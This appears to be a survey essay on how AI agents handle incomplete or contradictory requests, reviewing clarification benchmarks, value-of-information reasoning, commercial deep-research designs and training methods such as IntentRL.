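The paper's own summary figures are somewhat higher. In its discussion, GPT-5.2 scores 52.7% on incomplete requests and 56.0% on contradictory ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 41.7% and 82.7%. The abstract attributes the 52.7% to fluid mechanics, which must be a mistake, because the best fluid score is 28.5% in the detailed results and 29.8% in the discussion. The 52.7% is much closer to GPT-5.2's average over the four fields. By either set of figures, GPT-5.2 is better at finding what is missing and Gemini 2.5 Pro is better at confronting a contradiction.

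Somasekharan and colleagues also ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on 115 cases from CLAMBER, a test of clarification on general topics. The model resolved 86.1% of those but only 18.2% of the incomplete fluid problems. They conclude that computational science is much harder to clarify. It probably is, but a case in their benchmark can contain up to ten gaps and fails if the model misses one. GPT-5.2's fluid specifications contained 71% of the withheld details on average, but only 28.5% of those cases passed as grounded.

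The same rule makes omissions look harder than contradictions because the incomplete requests have about three times as many planted problems per case. But this can't fully explain the gap, since GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still did better on contradictions in every category when the team scored each problem separately.

The difference was largest for numerical controls and solver choices. When a request left these out, the models' final specifications included them only about 10–21% of the time, and the models settled them through the conversation 6–19% of the time. When a request gave conflicting numerical settings, the models settled 50–88% of the conflicts through the conversation. The models can evidently recognize when two mesh or solver settings conflict, but they mostly fail to notice that a setting is missing or don't treat it as worth asking about.

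The models may sometimes be right not to ask. The engineer with the rod wants a yes or no and may have no opinion about the time step. A good consultant would choose one, check that a smaller step gives the same answer, and mention it in the report. The benchmark counts that as a failure if the hidden specification contains a particular time step. For numerical controls, then, the low scores partly measure how often a model doesn't ask about choices that many users would gladly leave to it. This defence doesn't apply to the governing physics, where GPT-5.2 settled 54% of the gaps through conversation and the other four models settled 24–47%.

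All of these scores come from a prompt that tells the model to act as a requirements analyst and find missing details and contradictions. Somasekharan and colleagues also tried Gemini 2.5 Pro with a plainer prompt, which told it to ask whatever it would naturally ask before starting. The analyst prompt raised grounded resolution of contradictions by 18 percentage points in fluids and 11 in materials. For incomplete requests, it helped only in fluids, and the plainer prompt did about as well or better in the other three fields. Even the plainer prompt invited questions and forbade the model to solve the problem, so the scores are evidence of what models can find when prompted to look. Wen and colleagues' deep research agents, which had no such instructions, rarely asked questions.

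### When a silent guess is correct

Somasekharan and colleagues object to silent resolutions, even though they are correct by definition, because nobody can audit an assumption that the model neither asks about nor acknowledges. A correct guess also gives the scientist no reason to check the next one.

A shaft problem from the benchmark shows how a reasonable default can go wrong. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaScienceBench*, reprint the full conversation. The user wants the diameter of a solid shaft that won't twist too far under load, but gives no torque, length, material or limit on the twist. The hidden answers are 1,000,000 N·mm, 1,500 mm, an aluminium alloy with a shear modulus of about 26,000 N/mm², and 0.75°. The smallest safe diameter is

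d = [32TL/(πGφ)]^(1/4) ≈ 82 mm

where T is the torque, L the length, G the shear modulus and φ the permitted twist in radians. Suppose an agent asked about everything except the material and silently assumed steel, which is about three times as stiff. It would recommend a shaft of about 62 mm. Made of the aluminium alloy, that shaft would twist by about 2.3°, three times the limit. If the user had wanted steel, the same guess would have been correct, and nothing in the conversation would have looked any different.

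On the other hand, experts constantly fill gaps with defaults, and their work would be much slower if they didn't. In the hydraulic jump problem, Gemini's specification sets gravitational acceleration to 9.81 m/s² without asking, and few engineers would want to be asked. A default is safe when nearly everyone who sent that request would choose the same value, or when the answer barely depends on it, and neither is true of steel.

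Some of the paper's examples of silent resolution involve gaps that an agent could fill with little guessing about the user's intent. In one, the user wants to know how an L-shaped plate deforms with two edges clamped. The details meant to be missing are which two edges are clamped and whether the inner edges are free of load. Gemini asked about gravity and the mesh instead, then wrote the correct edges into its specification. But the request, as printed in the paper, already gives the clamped edges as x = 0 and y = 0, so Gemini may simply have read them. Finite-element software also normally leaves the inner edges free when the user specifies nothing there.

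In another example, the request is for steady heat conduction "with no time dependence" but includes the equation for temperature changing over time. Gemini dropped the time term without comment, as most physics students would. It did ask for the length of the slab and the temperatures at its ends, but the simulated user told it to make reasonable assumptions.

Gemini's specification for the slab explicitly uses the steady equation, so a user who reads it can see the choice and object. The benchmark still classifies this as silent because the conflict never came up in the conversation. "Silent resolution" therefore includes some choices that the model writes down, which makes it a broader label than "silent assumption". However, the specification doesn't mark which lines came from the user and which from the model, so a busy reader could easily miss the ones that need checking. Marking the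 source of each line would probably remove much of the danger without requiring the model to ask more questions, but the benchmark doesn't test that.

Correct silent guesses were also fairly uncommon, averaging about 7% of incomplete cases and 13% of contradictory ones across the five models in the detailed results. For GPT-5.2 on incomplete fluid problems, 28.5% of cases were grounded, 7.9% were correct silent guesses, and the remaining 64% failed. In that field, wrong or missing details are a much bigger problem than correct silent guesses.

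The most extreme silent result is Claude Sonnet 4.6's on contradictory PDE problems. It produced a correct specification in 31.5% of the 73 cases but didn't ground any of them in the conversation. The detailed results give no score for the relevance of its questions, which suggests that it asked none. They also give it zero for consistency with what the user had said, which is odd given how many specifications it got right. The set-up may have been faulty, so this is weak evidence about Claude's general habits. In the other three fields, it grounded 46–59% of the contradictory cases.

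### Newer models and more talkative users

Later models appear to recover much more of the missing information. Wu and colleagues included 40 SCICONVBENCH tasks in their benchmark and tested 23 model configurations. On the incomplete tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 recovered 99% of the withheld facts, Claude Fable 5.1 recovered 94%, and GPT-6 Astra, set to low reasoning effort, recovered 89%. GPT-5 nano, a small model from 2025, scored lowest, at 63%.

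That 99% isn't comparable with GPT-5.2's 28.5% for fluids, because Wu and colleagues give partial credit for each fact, while grounded resolution requires every one. The closest comparison is the share of withheld details that GPT-5.2's specifications got right, which was 71–79% depending on the field. The improvement is probably real, but it is more like a rise from about 75% to 99%.

Part of it may also come from the simulated user. Wu and colleagues had each model play both the agent and the researcher, so a better agent was also paired with a better simulated researcher. In one run of the shaft problem, the agent asked only whether the user wanted a formula or a number, and the simulated researcher replied with the length, material, shear modulus, torque and permitted twist. The agent got every number without having to work out that any was missing. In another run, a simulated researcher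 with a detailed personality answered one point at a time, and the agent needed five questions. Both conversations received full marks. Somasekharan and colleagues instructed their simulator not to volunteer anything, which tests more strictly whether the model knows what to ask.

Getting all the facts doesn't guarantee a good specification. Wu and colleagues looked at the incomplete SCICONVBENCH tasks that GPT-6 Astra failed. Across four simulated researchers with personalities, the model had recovered every required fact in 20–42% of those failures. Something went wrong after the questioning in these cases, for example the model losing sight of the intended task.

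Simulated users can't test one of the main difficulties with real ones, which is that they may not know the answer to a question, like Belkin and colleagues' searchers, or may give a wrong one, like Collins's laser builders. The simulator has the complete specification, so it answers a well-aimed question correctly or indicates that the specification doesn't cover the point. Somasekharan and colleagues haven't yet run their test with people. Until someone does, the scores are better evidence of how well an agent finds planted gaps than of how well it can work out a problem with a scientist who is still unsure what the problem is.

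### Gaps in papers, data and laboratories

Published methods also leave things out, even when the writers are trying to be complete. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers without looking at the original code. All 20 had been selected for talks or as highlights at a leading conference, but the team still wrote an addendum to each paper for the agents, with clarifications from its authors.

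The addenda show that a careful reader may need to consult the authors before attempting a replication. They don't show how many details were missing, because they also told agents which parts of a paper they could ignore. PaperBench gave agents these clarifications in advance, and the best agent of the time still scored only 21%, so the score mostly reflects difficulty in carrying out the work. An agent replicating an ordinary paper would also have to notice the gaps, and might have nobody to ask.

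Data files can be just as incomplete. In one of Wu and colleagues' biology tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to say which of three comparisons between tissues showed "negligible effects" on gene activity, using an exact binomial test and a 5% threshold. Before running any tests, the agent inspected the workbook, which covered 25,402 genes in 90 samples. It then noted that the request did not define "negligible" or what should count as a success in the binomial test, and that the file did not show which samples came from the same subject. The agent proposed an answer to each point and asked for approval.

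The simulated researcher approved the plan, describing the proposals as working choices and not as the original method. The analysis found that the two sets of blood samples differed least. But about half of the genes still differed between them at the 5% level, so the agent reported the effect as the smallest without calling it negligible. This is nearly a model of how to handle an incomplete request, because the agent made every assumption visible before starting the work. The approved assumptions could still be wrong, however. Neither the agent nor the researcher knew whether the samples were paired, and if they were, the tests should have accounted for that.

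Some gaps appear only after the work starts. In another run of the same task, the agent and the researcher had agreed on an analysis in R, but the agent then found that R wasn't installed. It stopped and asked whether it could use Python instead. The researcher agreed, provided the agent labeled the results as coming from a different statistical test. SCICONVBENCH doesn't cover this situation, because its conversations end before any work starts.

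In a laboratory, an agent may also need to ask about the objects in front of it, because it can't easily tell from a camera image whether a beaker of clear liquid holds water, a buffer or waste. *Organa* (Darvish, Skreta and colleagues, 2024) describes a robotic chemistry assistant that takes spoken or typed instructions and uses a language model to work out the goal of an experiment. The assistant locates the containers and instruments on the bench with cameras, then asks the chemist what each one is for.

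One of Organa's experiments measured how the redox potential of a quinone, a candidate material for batteries, changes with acidity. Although the experiment can be described in one sentence, the robot had to carry out a 19-step plan. The plan required six pH values from 4 to 9, a different buffer for each part of that range, 30 seconds of electrode polishing before each measurement, and a voltage sweep between −1.5 and 0.5 V at 100 mV per second. A chemist might leave the polishing out of a request because everyone in the laboratory does it, but a worn electrode gives inconsistent readings.

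Organa also consults the chemist when it finds an outlier or ambiguity during a run. In a user study, chemists saved 80% of their time on average and reported less than half as much frustration and physical demand. Those gains come from the whole system, including a robot that polishes electrodes, so they don't show how much the questions contributed.

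## When is a clarifying question worth asking?

A clarifying question is worth asking when the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the time and effort of getting it. An answer has a benefit only if it could change what the agent does. Decision theorists call this benefit the value of information. In recent tests, agents did much better on underspecified tasks when they had someone to ask. However, they often kept searching when only the user could settle the matter, and they asked about details that made no difference almost as often as about details that did.

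### The value of an answer

The engineer may be asking about the rod at today's flow rate (reading A) or at every rate the pump can reach (reading B). Suppose the agent gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3. Doing the task the engineer meant is worth 1, and doing the other is worth 0.2 because some of the work carries over.

If the agent acts at once, its best choice is A, with an expected value of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76. If the engineer first says which reading is right, the agent always does the right task, which is worth 1. The difference is the value of perfect information:

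E[maxₐ U(a)] − maxₐ E[U(a)] = 1 − 0.76 = 0.24

U(a) is the worth of action a. In the first term the agent learns the intended reading and then picks the best action, while in the second it has to pick before it knows the reading. The agent should ask the question when the combined loss from the engineer's time and the delay is less than 0.24.

With two readings like these, the formula reduces to (1 − p)(1 − w), where p is the probability of the likelier reading and w is the value of doing the wrong task. A question is therefore worth little if the agent is nearly sure, or if a wrong guess does little harm. A rule such as "ask whenever confidence is below 80%" depends only on p. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead had agents weigh the expected gain from a question against the effort it requires from the user. This method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives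 in 20 Questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. In those settings, an agent can list most of the possible answers, which is probably harder to do for a research request.

Real answers are also sometimes wrong. If the engineer's answer is right only 90% of the time, following it is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, and the most the agent should give up to get it falls to 0.16. At 70% the answer is worth nothing, because following it yields 0.76, the same as acting at once. Even a well-aimed question may not be worth asking if the scientist is as unsure as Belkin and colleagues' searchers were.

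The agent may also have more than two options. If simulating both today's flow rate and the pump's full range reduces the payoff by only 0.05, the agent can get 0.95 without asking, so an answer is worth only 0.05.

### Long runs, searches and unnoticed gaps

If the simulation takes ten minutes and the agent states its assumption, the engineer can spot a wrong guess and ask for another run. The wrong task might then be worth 0.9 instead of 0.2, and the value of asking drops to 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. But if the simulation takes four days, the engineer loses four days to a wrong guess and may miss a deadline, so the value of asking is again 0.24 or more.

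Guessing first also depends on the user explaining what went wrong. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) had 19 people play the operator for an agent that planned routes, schedules and staffing. The operators knew facts about the day that were missing from the agent's records. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it. A standard user simulator did this in 7% of its replies. Tests with simulated users may therefore overstate how easy it is to recover from a wrong guess.

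In a long run, the agent also has to decide when to ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the missing information at set points in a run, whether or not they had asked for it. It counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. On short tool-use tasks with the goal left out, agents solved 78% when they received it 10% of the way through, 50% at 30%, and 39% at 70%. Without it, they solved 40%. When the missing information was an input, such as which file to use, the benefit faded more slowly and lasted until about halfway through the run.

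Those tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so "10% of the way through" means the first or second action. In practice, the finding means an agent should settle the goal before it starts. In Gulati and colleagues' own results on code-repair tasks, however, learning the goal 90% of the way through raised success from 46% to 71%, which contradicts their claim that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none.

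When agents could choose whether and when to ask for clarification, they asked late or not at all. Each model ran 100 sessions of simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of them, on average 43% of the way through; Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, about halfway through; and Gemini 3 Flash asked in none.

Sometimes the agent can find the answer without the user. Suppose a correct result is worth 1, asking a question subtracts 0.10, and searching the engineer's files subtracts 0.02 and has an even chance of settling the matter. Searching first and asking only if necessary is worth 1 − 0.02 − 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.93, against 0.90 for asking straight away. But if the files don't cover the point, searching first only subtracts another 0.02. The pump's maximum flow rate is probably in a manual, but whether the engineer cares about that rate probably isn't written down anywhere.

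This arithmetic doesn't help an agent that fails to notice the gap. If it wrongly gives reading A a probability of 0.99, it values the question at 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 and goes ahead without asking, although the true value is 0.24. If reading B never occurs to it, it sees no value in asking. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), a study of agents that must choose between exploring further and acting, likewise identifies well-calibrated starting probabilities as the key to good decisions.

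### How much success an answer restores

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, measured what agents lose when a long task is incomplete and how much they regain when they can ask. Their method, developed at the data company Scale AI, starts with complete tasks from existing benchmarks. A language model picks out pieces of information that could be removed and labels each as part of the goal, a constraint, an input or context. It also scores how badly a wrong value would damage the result (criticality) and how easily an agent could recover the right one (guessability). The priority for removal is

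criticality × (1 − guessability)

which has nearly the same form as (1 − w)(1 − p). For the final benchmark, the model deleted one or two pieces from each request. In one example, the original request is to calculate each employee's earnings from an attendance file and a list of pay rates. The shortened request still names both files and the columns of the output, but no longer mentions the calculation.

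The scores are only a model's estimates, so Pu and colleagues also ran agents on the shortened requests. They called a gap *outcome-critical* if every trial failed, *divergent* if some trials succeeded but the results varied, and *benign* if agents reliably succeeded. They discarded requests that had become a different complete task, such as "find all users" instead of "find all users aged 18 to 34".

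This left 285 incomplete tasks: 100 in tool use (from MCP-Atlas), 85 in simulated office work (from TheAgentCompany) and 100 in code repair (from SWE-Bench Pro). A simulated user answered questions about the deleted details and told the agent to use its judgement on everything else. The first three columns of numbers give the percentage of tasks that a model solved in at least one of three attempts.

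| Tasks | Model | Complete request | Incomplete, nobody to ask | Incomplete, user available | Runs with a question (%) | Questions per run that had any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 73 | 1.10 |
| Tool use | Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 46 | 72 | 63 | 1.06 |
| Tool use | GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 97 | 1.73 |
| Tool use | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 | 73 | 1.11 |
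| Tool use | Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 | 50 | 1.05 |
| Office work | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.5 | 31.8 | 38.9 | 48 | 1.30 |
| Office work | Gemini 3 Pro | 53.8 | 31.7 | 36.5 | 18 | 1.06 |
| Office work | GPT-5.2 | 61.5 | 33.8 | 40.3 | 87 | 1.81 |
| Office work | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.8 | 29.4 | 35.3 | 79 | 1.18 |
| Office work | Gemini 3 Flash | 69.2 | 31.8 | 36.0 | 32 | 1.09 |
| Code repair | Gemini 3 Pro | 93.3 | 69 | 73 | 12 | 1.89 |
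| Code repair | GPT-5.2 | 88.0 | 69 | 91 | 81 | 1.18 |
| Code repair | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.0 | 79 | 79 | 11 | 1.00 |
| Code repair | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.7 | 73 | 72 | 0 | – |

On the tool-use tasks, letting the models ask a user restored a little over half of the lost success on average. (For Gemini 3 Pro, a breakdown elsewhere in the paper gives a gain of 31 points instead of 26.) The three scores of 100% overstate the loss slightly, because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that those three models had already solved, and the models might not have solved every complete task again on a fresh attempt.

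Nearly all of the gain came from outcome-critical gaps. On tool-use tasks with these gaps, success rose from 8–14% to 52–76%. It rose by at most 13 points with divergent gaps and changed by no more than 10 points in either direction with benign ones. The value of information predicts this pattern. However, the gaps were labeled using earlier trials of the same tasks, which partly explains the low starting scores.

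The number of questions a model asks is a poor guide to how much they help. On tool use, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, though GPT-5.2 asked about 1.7 questions per run and Sonnet about 0.8. On code repair, GPT-5.2's readiness to ask brought a gain of 22 points, while Sonnet seldom asked and gained nothing. GPT-5.2's approach is better if the user's time is ignored. Pu and colleagues did not weigh the gains against that time, so their results can't show when the extra questions are justified.

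Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked fewer questions when told that the user was busy. Over 300 tool-use runs, it asked 266 questions when its instructions described a supervisor waiting to help, and 124 when they described a busy executive. It gained 25.6 points of partial credit with the supervisor and 16.7 with the executive, so the extra 142 questions added about half as much credit per question as the first 124. Sonnet evidently dropped many of its less useful questions with the executive, but also some that would have helped.

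Replacing details with vague phrases can hurt performance more than deleting them. In a separate check on office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash solved 30% when details were deleted but only 19% when they were replaced with phrases such as "the file". Pu and colleagues suggest that a model may notice when a detail is missing, but a vague phrase can lead it to guess confidently and wrongly.

### Searching instead of asking

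Research agents can keep looking things up instead of asking, which office assistants often can't do. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents recognise when searching can't resolve an ambiguity. Its 211 tasks, mostly in Chinese, cover subjects including medicine, finance and academic research. Each task is a chain of factual questions in which later steps depend on earlier answers.

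The chains contain 463 ambiguous points, where several people or works fit a description, the request doesn't specify which version or ranking criterion applies, or the request contains a factual error. A simulated user has a clue for each point that resolves the ambiguity.

Without a hint that a task might be ambiguous, the best of eleven models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, got 43.1% of the final answers right. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 40.8%, Claude Opus 4.7 got 39.8%, and Qwen3.6-Max came last with 12.3%. Ambiguity accounted for much of the difficulty, since Gemini got 81% of the unambiguous versions right and Doubao 71%.

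Tao and colleagues then compared what agents using nine different models did at the same 146 ambiguous points. Agents that searched and then asked got past the point 93.4% of the time on average, compared with 56.5% for those that guessed without much searching and 51.9% for those that searched repeatedly and then guessed. For eight of the nine models, searching repeatedly before guessing did worse than guessing without much searching.

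The difference between the two kinds of guessing is small, and searching may not have caused it, because agents chose how much to search and probably searched more when a point was harder. Asking has a much larger advantage, though the benchmark guarantees some of it by always giving the user a clue that works. Searching was still useful. Doubao's overall score fell to 2.4% without a search tool, and a search can reveal that several candidates fit the description. The serious mistake is to then pick one without asking the user.

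Warning the models to expect ambiguity roughly doubled the number of questions they asked, from an average of 0.55 per task to 1.05. Across the ten models with results for both prompts, the F1 score for detecting ambiguity rose from 45% to 65%, but final accuracy rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%. Among the leading models, Gemini's accuracy improved most, reaching 53.1%, while Claude Opus 4.7's slipped to 38.9% even though it got past more of the intermediate steps. Better detection doesn't translate directly into correct answers because missing one ambiguity can invalidate a whole chain of steps.

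Asking often is also a different skill from asking well. Without the warning, Qwen3.6-Max asked 0.07 questions per task, but nearly 90% of those questions got it past the ambiguous point. MiniMax-M2.7 asked 0.61 per task, and about 61% of its questions got it past that point.

### Questions that would change the plan

An agent that knows it should ask still has to choose what to ask about. Tang and colleagues tested this with 43 planning tasks, where an optimisation program can calculate how much each missing fact matters. They use the worst case instead of an average. For a fact h, the regret is

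Δₕ = minₓ max{loss of plan x if h is false, loss of plan x if h is true}

The regret is zero when the same plan is best whatever the answer. In one task, a factory wants the most profitable blend of sweets. The true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so the agent has no reason to ask about it. The true price of maltose does change the best blend, so it is worth asking about.

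For many of the facts that mattered, Tang and colleagues added a "twin" that sounded equally important but changed nothing. In a task with two minibuses, it mattered that the first had to be back by 10:00, but not that the second had to be back by 10:40. Before submitting a first plan, the three models that regularly asked questions learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the twins. On the larger tasks, they showed no preference for the facts that mattered. GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task there but learned only 37% of those facts.

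When GPT-6.1 Sol had to ask for missing facts, its first plan was impossible to carry out in 58% of tasks. When it had every fact in advance, its average loss was only 0.03 on a scale where 1 is an unusable plan, so the main difficulty was the missing facts rather than the planning.

The test made asking questions harder than it is in real life, because the operator answered only questions about specific objects. An open question like "Are there any other constraints?", which a librarian or consultant might well ask first, got no useful reply. This rule probably lowered the share of facts that agents learned, but it doesn't explain why they learned about twins nearly as often as they learned facts that mattered.

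The value of a fact also depends on what else the agent knows. In the minibus task, the 10:00 deadline had a regret of 0.353 for an agent that knew only the records, but 0.007 for one that knew everything else. For a 25-minute limit on each ride, the regret was 0 for the first agent and 0.141 for the second. A fixed list of questions will therefore include some that earlier answers have made pointless, and may omit others that those answers have made important.

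### What a question costs the scientist

Pu and colleagues list three drawbacks of asking questions: they break the user's concentration, hold up the work until the user replies, and erode trust if they come too often. The disruption to concentration may be modest. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026), a study of proactive AI support with 30 participants, people generally did not find the agent disruptive, but they could choose whether to engage with it. A question that halts an overnight simulation is harder to ignore, and the work may not resume until morning.

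A question can also add requirements that the task didn't have. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gave web-browsing agents tasks that simulated users described in their own words. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about a requirement that the user had left out. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting barely changed its score on these requests (from 0.434 to 0.421).

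On tasks such as sending an email or booking a stay, where the original request was already complete, forcing the agent to ask a question lowered its score from 0.583 to 0.472. The simulated user answered with new constraints, but the scoring still followed the original instructions. Some of that drop may therefore be unfair to the agent, but the result still shows that an unnecessary question can do harm.

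Some questions hand work back to the scientist. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) examined sessions in which a person worked with coding agents to speed up small programs that run on graphics chips. It counted 35 structured questions from the agent, 24 of which offered the option to accept the current state or stop. A busy user might take that option even if more work would have helped. The large improvements came after the person questioned a supposed limit or pointed the agent to a different part of the system, and none followed a message that supplied missing information. This is only one project, but it shows that an agent can have all the facts it needs and still stop too soon.

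### How often agents ask in practice

The best field data come from programming, where many people already use agents every day. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 interactive sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

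Only 13% of the agent's stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and another 21% of stops were to get diagnostic information or test results. Some of the requests for diagnostics or test results give the user work that the agent might have done itself, though it may not have had access to the system it needed to test.

In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) studied sessions that open-source developers had agreed to share. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, which the researchers note is much lower than Anthropic's rate. Users interrupted it in 3.5–5.2% of turns and pushed back after about 46% of prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The SWE-chat and Anthropic datasets cover different users and periods, and it isn't clear which is closer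 to typical use.

Some corrections concern details that a question could have settled, but others concern bugs in work that the agent had understood, so the high rate of pushback doesn't prove that agents should ask fifteen times as often. Anthropic's figures on interruptions don't separate these cases either, because the largest group, at 32%, combines missing technical context with corrections.

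A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), found that in about 400,000 sessions, people made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. This suggests that users may welcome questions about what to do more than questions about how to do it. The engineer with the rod, for example, would probably have a view on which flow rates to cover but leave the time step to the agent. This is only a rough guide for science, where the choice of method can determine whether anyone believes the result.

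## How are research systems built and trained to draw out a goal?

Most commercial research systems clarify the request before they begin the research, either by asking questions in a separate step or by showing the user a plan to correct. Researchers have also trained small models to ask clarifying questions, and these recover much more of what a request leaves out than models without this training. However, most of the evidence comes from simulated users who know exactly what they want, and the few tests with people found smaller gains.

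### Before, during and after the run

A system can consult the scientist before the research starts, during it, or once there is a result. The engineer with the rod could give the flow speed at the start, look at an early simulation, or send back the finished report.

OpenAI's deep research product in ChatGPT asks clarifying questions before it starts researching. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Deep research*, an intermediate model such as GPT-4.1 first asks about the user's goals, preferences and constraints. An intermediate model then rewrites the request and the answers as a detailed prompt, which the deep research model carries out. Developers who call the deep research model directly get only this last step. The model is designed to take a complete prompt, so it starts researching without asking for more information. In this product, at least, the research model doesn't ask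 questions because OpenAI deliberately gave that task to another model.

The rewriting step could introduce new guesses. A sample prompt in OpenAI's *Deep Research Agents Cookbook* instructs the rewriting model to keep every detail the user gave, invent none, and mark anything essential but missing as open-ended. For the rod, the rewritten prompt would list the flow speed as unspecified, and a good agent could then report the speed at which shedding begins. This works well when one number is missing, but if the channel width, the temperature and the purpose are also open, the agent has to cover many combinations or choose among them.

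Google's developer documentation, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, describes an option called collaborative planning, which a developer has to switch on. The agent then returns a proposed plan instead of a report, and the user can revise the plan several times before approving it. In Google's example, the user asks for research on the company's TPU chips, reads the plan, and asks for more on how the chips differ from competitors' hardware and less on their history.

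A plan suits people who can spot a wrong choice more easily than they can describe the right one. Like a stated assumption, though, it helps only with the choices it mentions. If the plan leaves out the channel walls, the engineer has nothing about them to correct, whereas a question about the walls would at least bring them up.

Co-Scientist, Google's system for proposing research hypotheses, starts from a goal written in ordinary language. *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis and Natarajan, 2025) explains that the system turns the goal into a research plan configuration. A supervisor agent manages this configuration and assigns work to other agents, which generate, criticise and rank hypotheses. Scientists can supply their own seed ideas and comment on the results. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), which announces the current version and a *Nature*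 paper about it, adds that the supervisor breaks broad goals into steps and can pursue several directions at once. Neither announcement mentions the system asking scientists what they meant.

That matters less when the goal is already precise. In one early test, experts asked Co-Scientist to explain how one family of mobile DNA elements comes to exist in many species of bacteria. It proposed that the elements interact with the tails of various bacteria-infecting viruses, a mechanism the experts had already discovered but not yet published. This is impressive evidence that the system can answer a well-posed question, but much weaker evidence that it can help a scientist formulate one.

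Other designs let the scientist step in during the run. *OmniScientist* (2025) describes a system that reviews literature, runs experiments and writes papers, with a protocol that lets researchers offer suggestions or change its course. Corrections made during the run can draw on what the system has found so far. A scientist who waits until the end has a complete result to react to, but the system may already have worked for hours on the wrong task.

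### Why a model learns to answer instead of asking

Developers commonly train language models on people's ratings of the models' replies. If raters see one reply at a time, a clarifying question is at a disadvantage, because its benefit comes later in the conversation. Suppose one reply to the engineer is a full report on today's flow rate, and another asks whether the pump's whole range matters. The question may well lead to a better report, but a rater who sees only the question can't take that report into account. Training on such ratings would teach the model to guess what the engineer wants instead of asking.

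Su and Cardie suspected much the same cause. The remedy is to judge a question by what happens after the user replies. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) describes how Zhang and colleagues had earlier done this with simulated replies, preferring the question whose answer most helped the model recover what a given user had meant.

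Training may also fail to teach research agents to ask questions. If an agent trains alone on complete prompts and is rewarded for its final report, it has nobody to ask and gains nothing by asking. Including a user in training, even a simulated one, lets the agent ask questions and benefit from the answers.

### A map of possible intents

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IntentRL*, trained a model to question the user before a separate deep research agent starts work. They began with 50 tasks from DeepResearch Bench. For each task, GPT-4.1 wrote a vaguer version of the request and listed the constraints it had removed, which the paper calls shallow intents. It also picked out deep intents from the task's grading rubric, which are requirements that depend on the user's preferences and can't be settled by searching.

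Gemini 3 Pro then arranged the intents for each task into a graph. Each node is a multiple-choice question, and each answer determines which questions come next. One task is about how a group of firms is involved in AI. If the user cares about the firms' external activities, the next question is whether to cover their investments or their products. If the user cares about internal strategy, the next question is whether to cover strategic direction or staff training. Both routes lead to a question about how the report should conclude.

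Different routes through a graph represent users who want different things from the same request. The 50 graphs yielded 371 routes, and Gemini wrote a dialogue for each, for a total of 2,347 turns.

The model being trained, Qwen2.5-7B, earns a reward for each question:

R = 2C + F if the question has no fault, and R = −2P + F if it does

C measures how similar in meaning the question is to the closest intent open in the graph at that point, using a small text-embedding model. F is 1 for a single question, 0.5 for two at once and 0 for more. P is a penalty for repeating a question, straying off topic or merely restating the request.

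Suppose the engineer's hidden intent is to cover the pump's full range. A single question about the range with a similarity of 0.8 earns 2 × 0.8 + 1 = 2.6. If the model repeats the question, the penalty is 2 and the reward falls to −3. A second repeat earns −7. The training method, GRPO, samples several questions at the same point in a dialogue and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

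Training has two stages. The first uses only the prepared dialogues, without penalties. The resulting model opened conversations well but later drifted off topic and kept repeating questions after the user objected, because its training data included no dialogues that went wrong. For the second stage, Luo and colleagues had this model talk to a simulated user, added those conversations to the original data, and trained a fresh copy of Qwen on the combined set, this time with the penalties.

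They tested the result on the other 50 tasks. The model asked nine questions, another model summarised the dialogue as a detailed request, and an existing research agent wrote the report. The table gives the overall report scores.

| Research agent | No clarification | Built-in clarification | IntentRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 39.4 | 40.7 | 43.7 |
| OpenAI | 36.6 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| Gemini | 39.4 | – | 45.3 |
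| Tavily | 39.4 | – | 42.1 |

IntentRL beat the built-in clarification modules by 2.9 points with Qwen and 4.6 with OpenAI. For the OpenAI comparison, Luo and colleagues recreated the clarification step using GPT-4.1 and a prompt from OpenAI's documentation, so it doesn't test ChatGPT itself. They also conclude that stronger research agents benefit more from clarification, but their table gives little support for this, since OpenAI's agent gained the most and had the lowest score without clarification.

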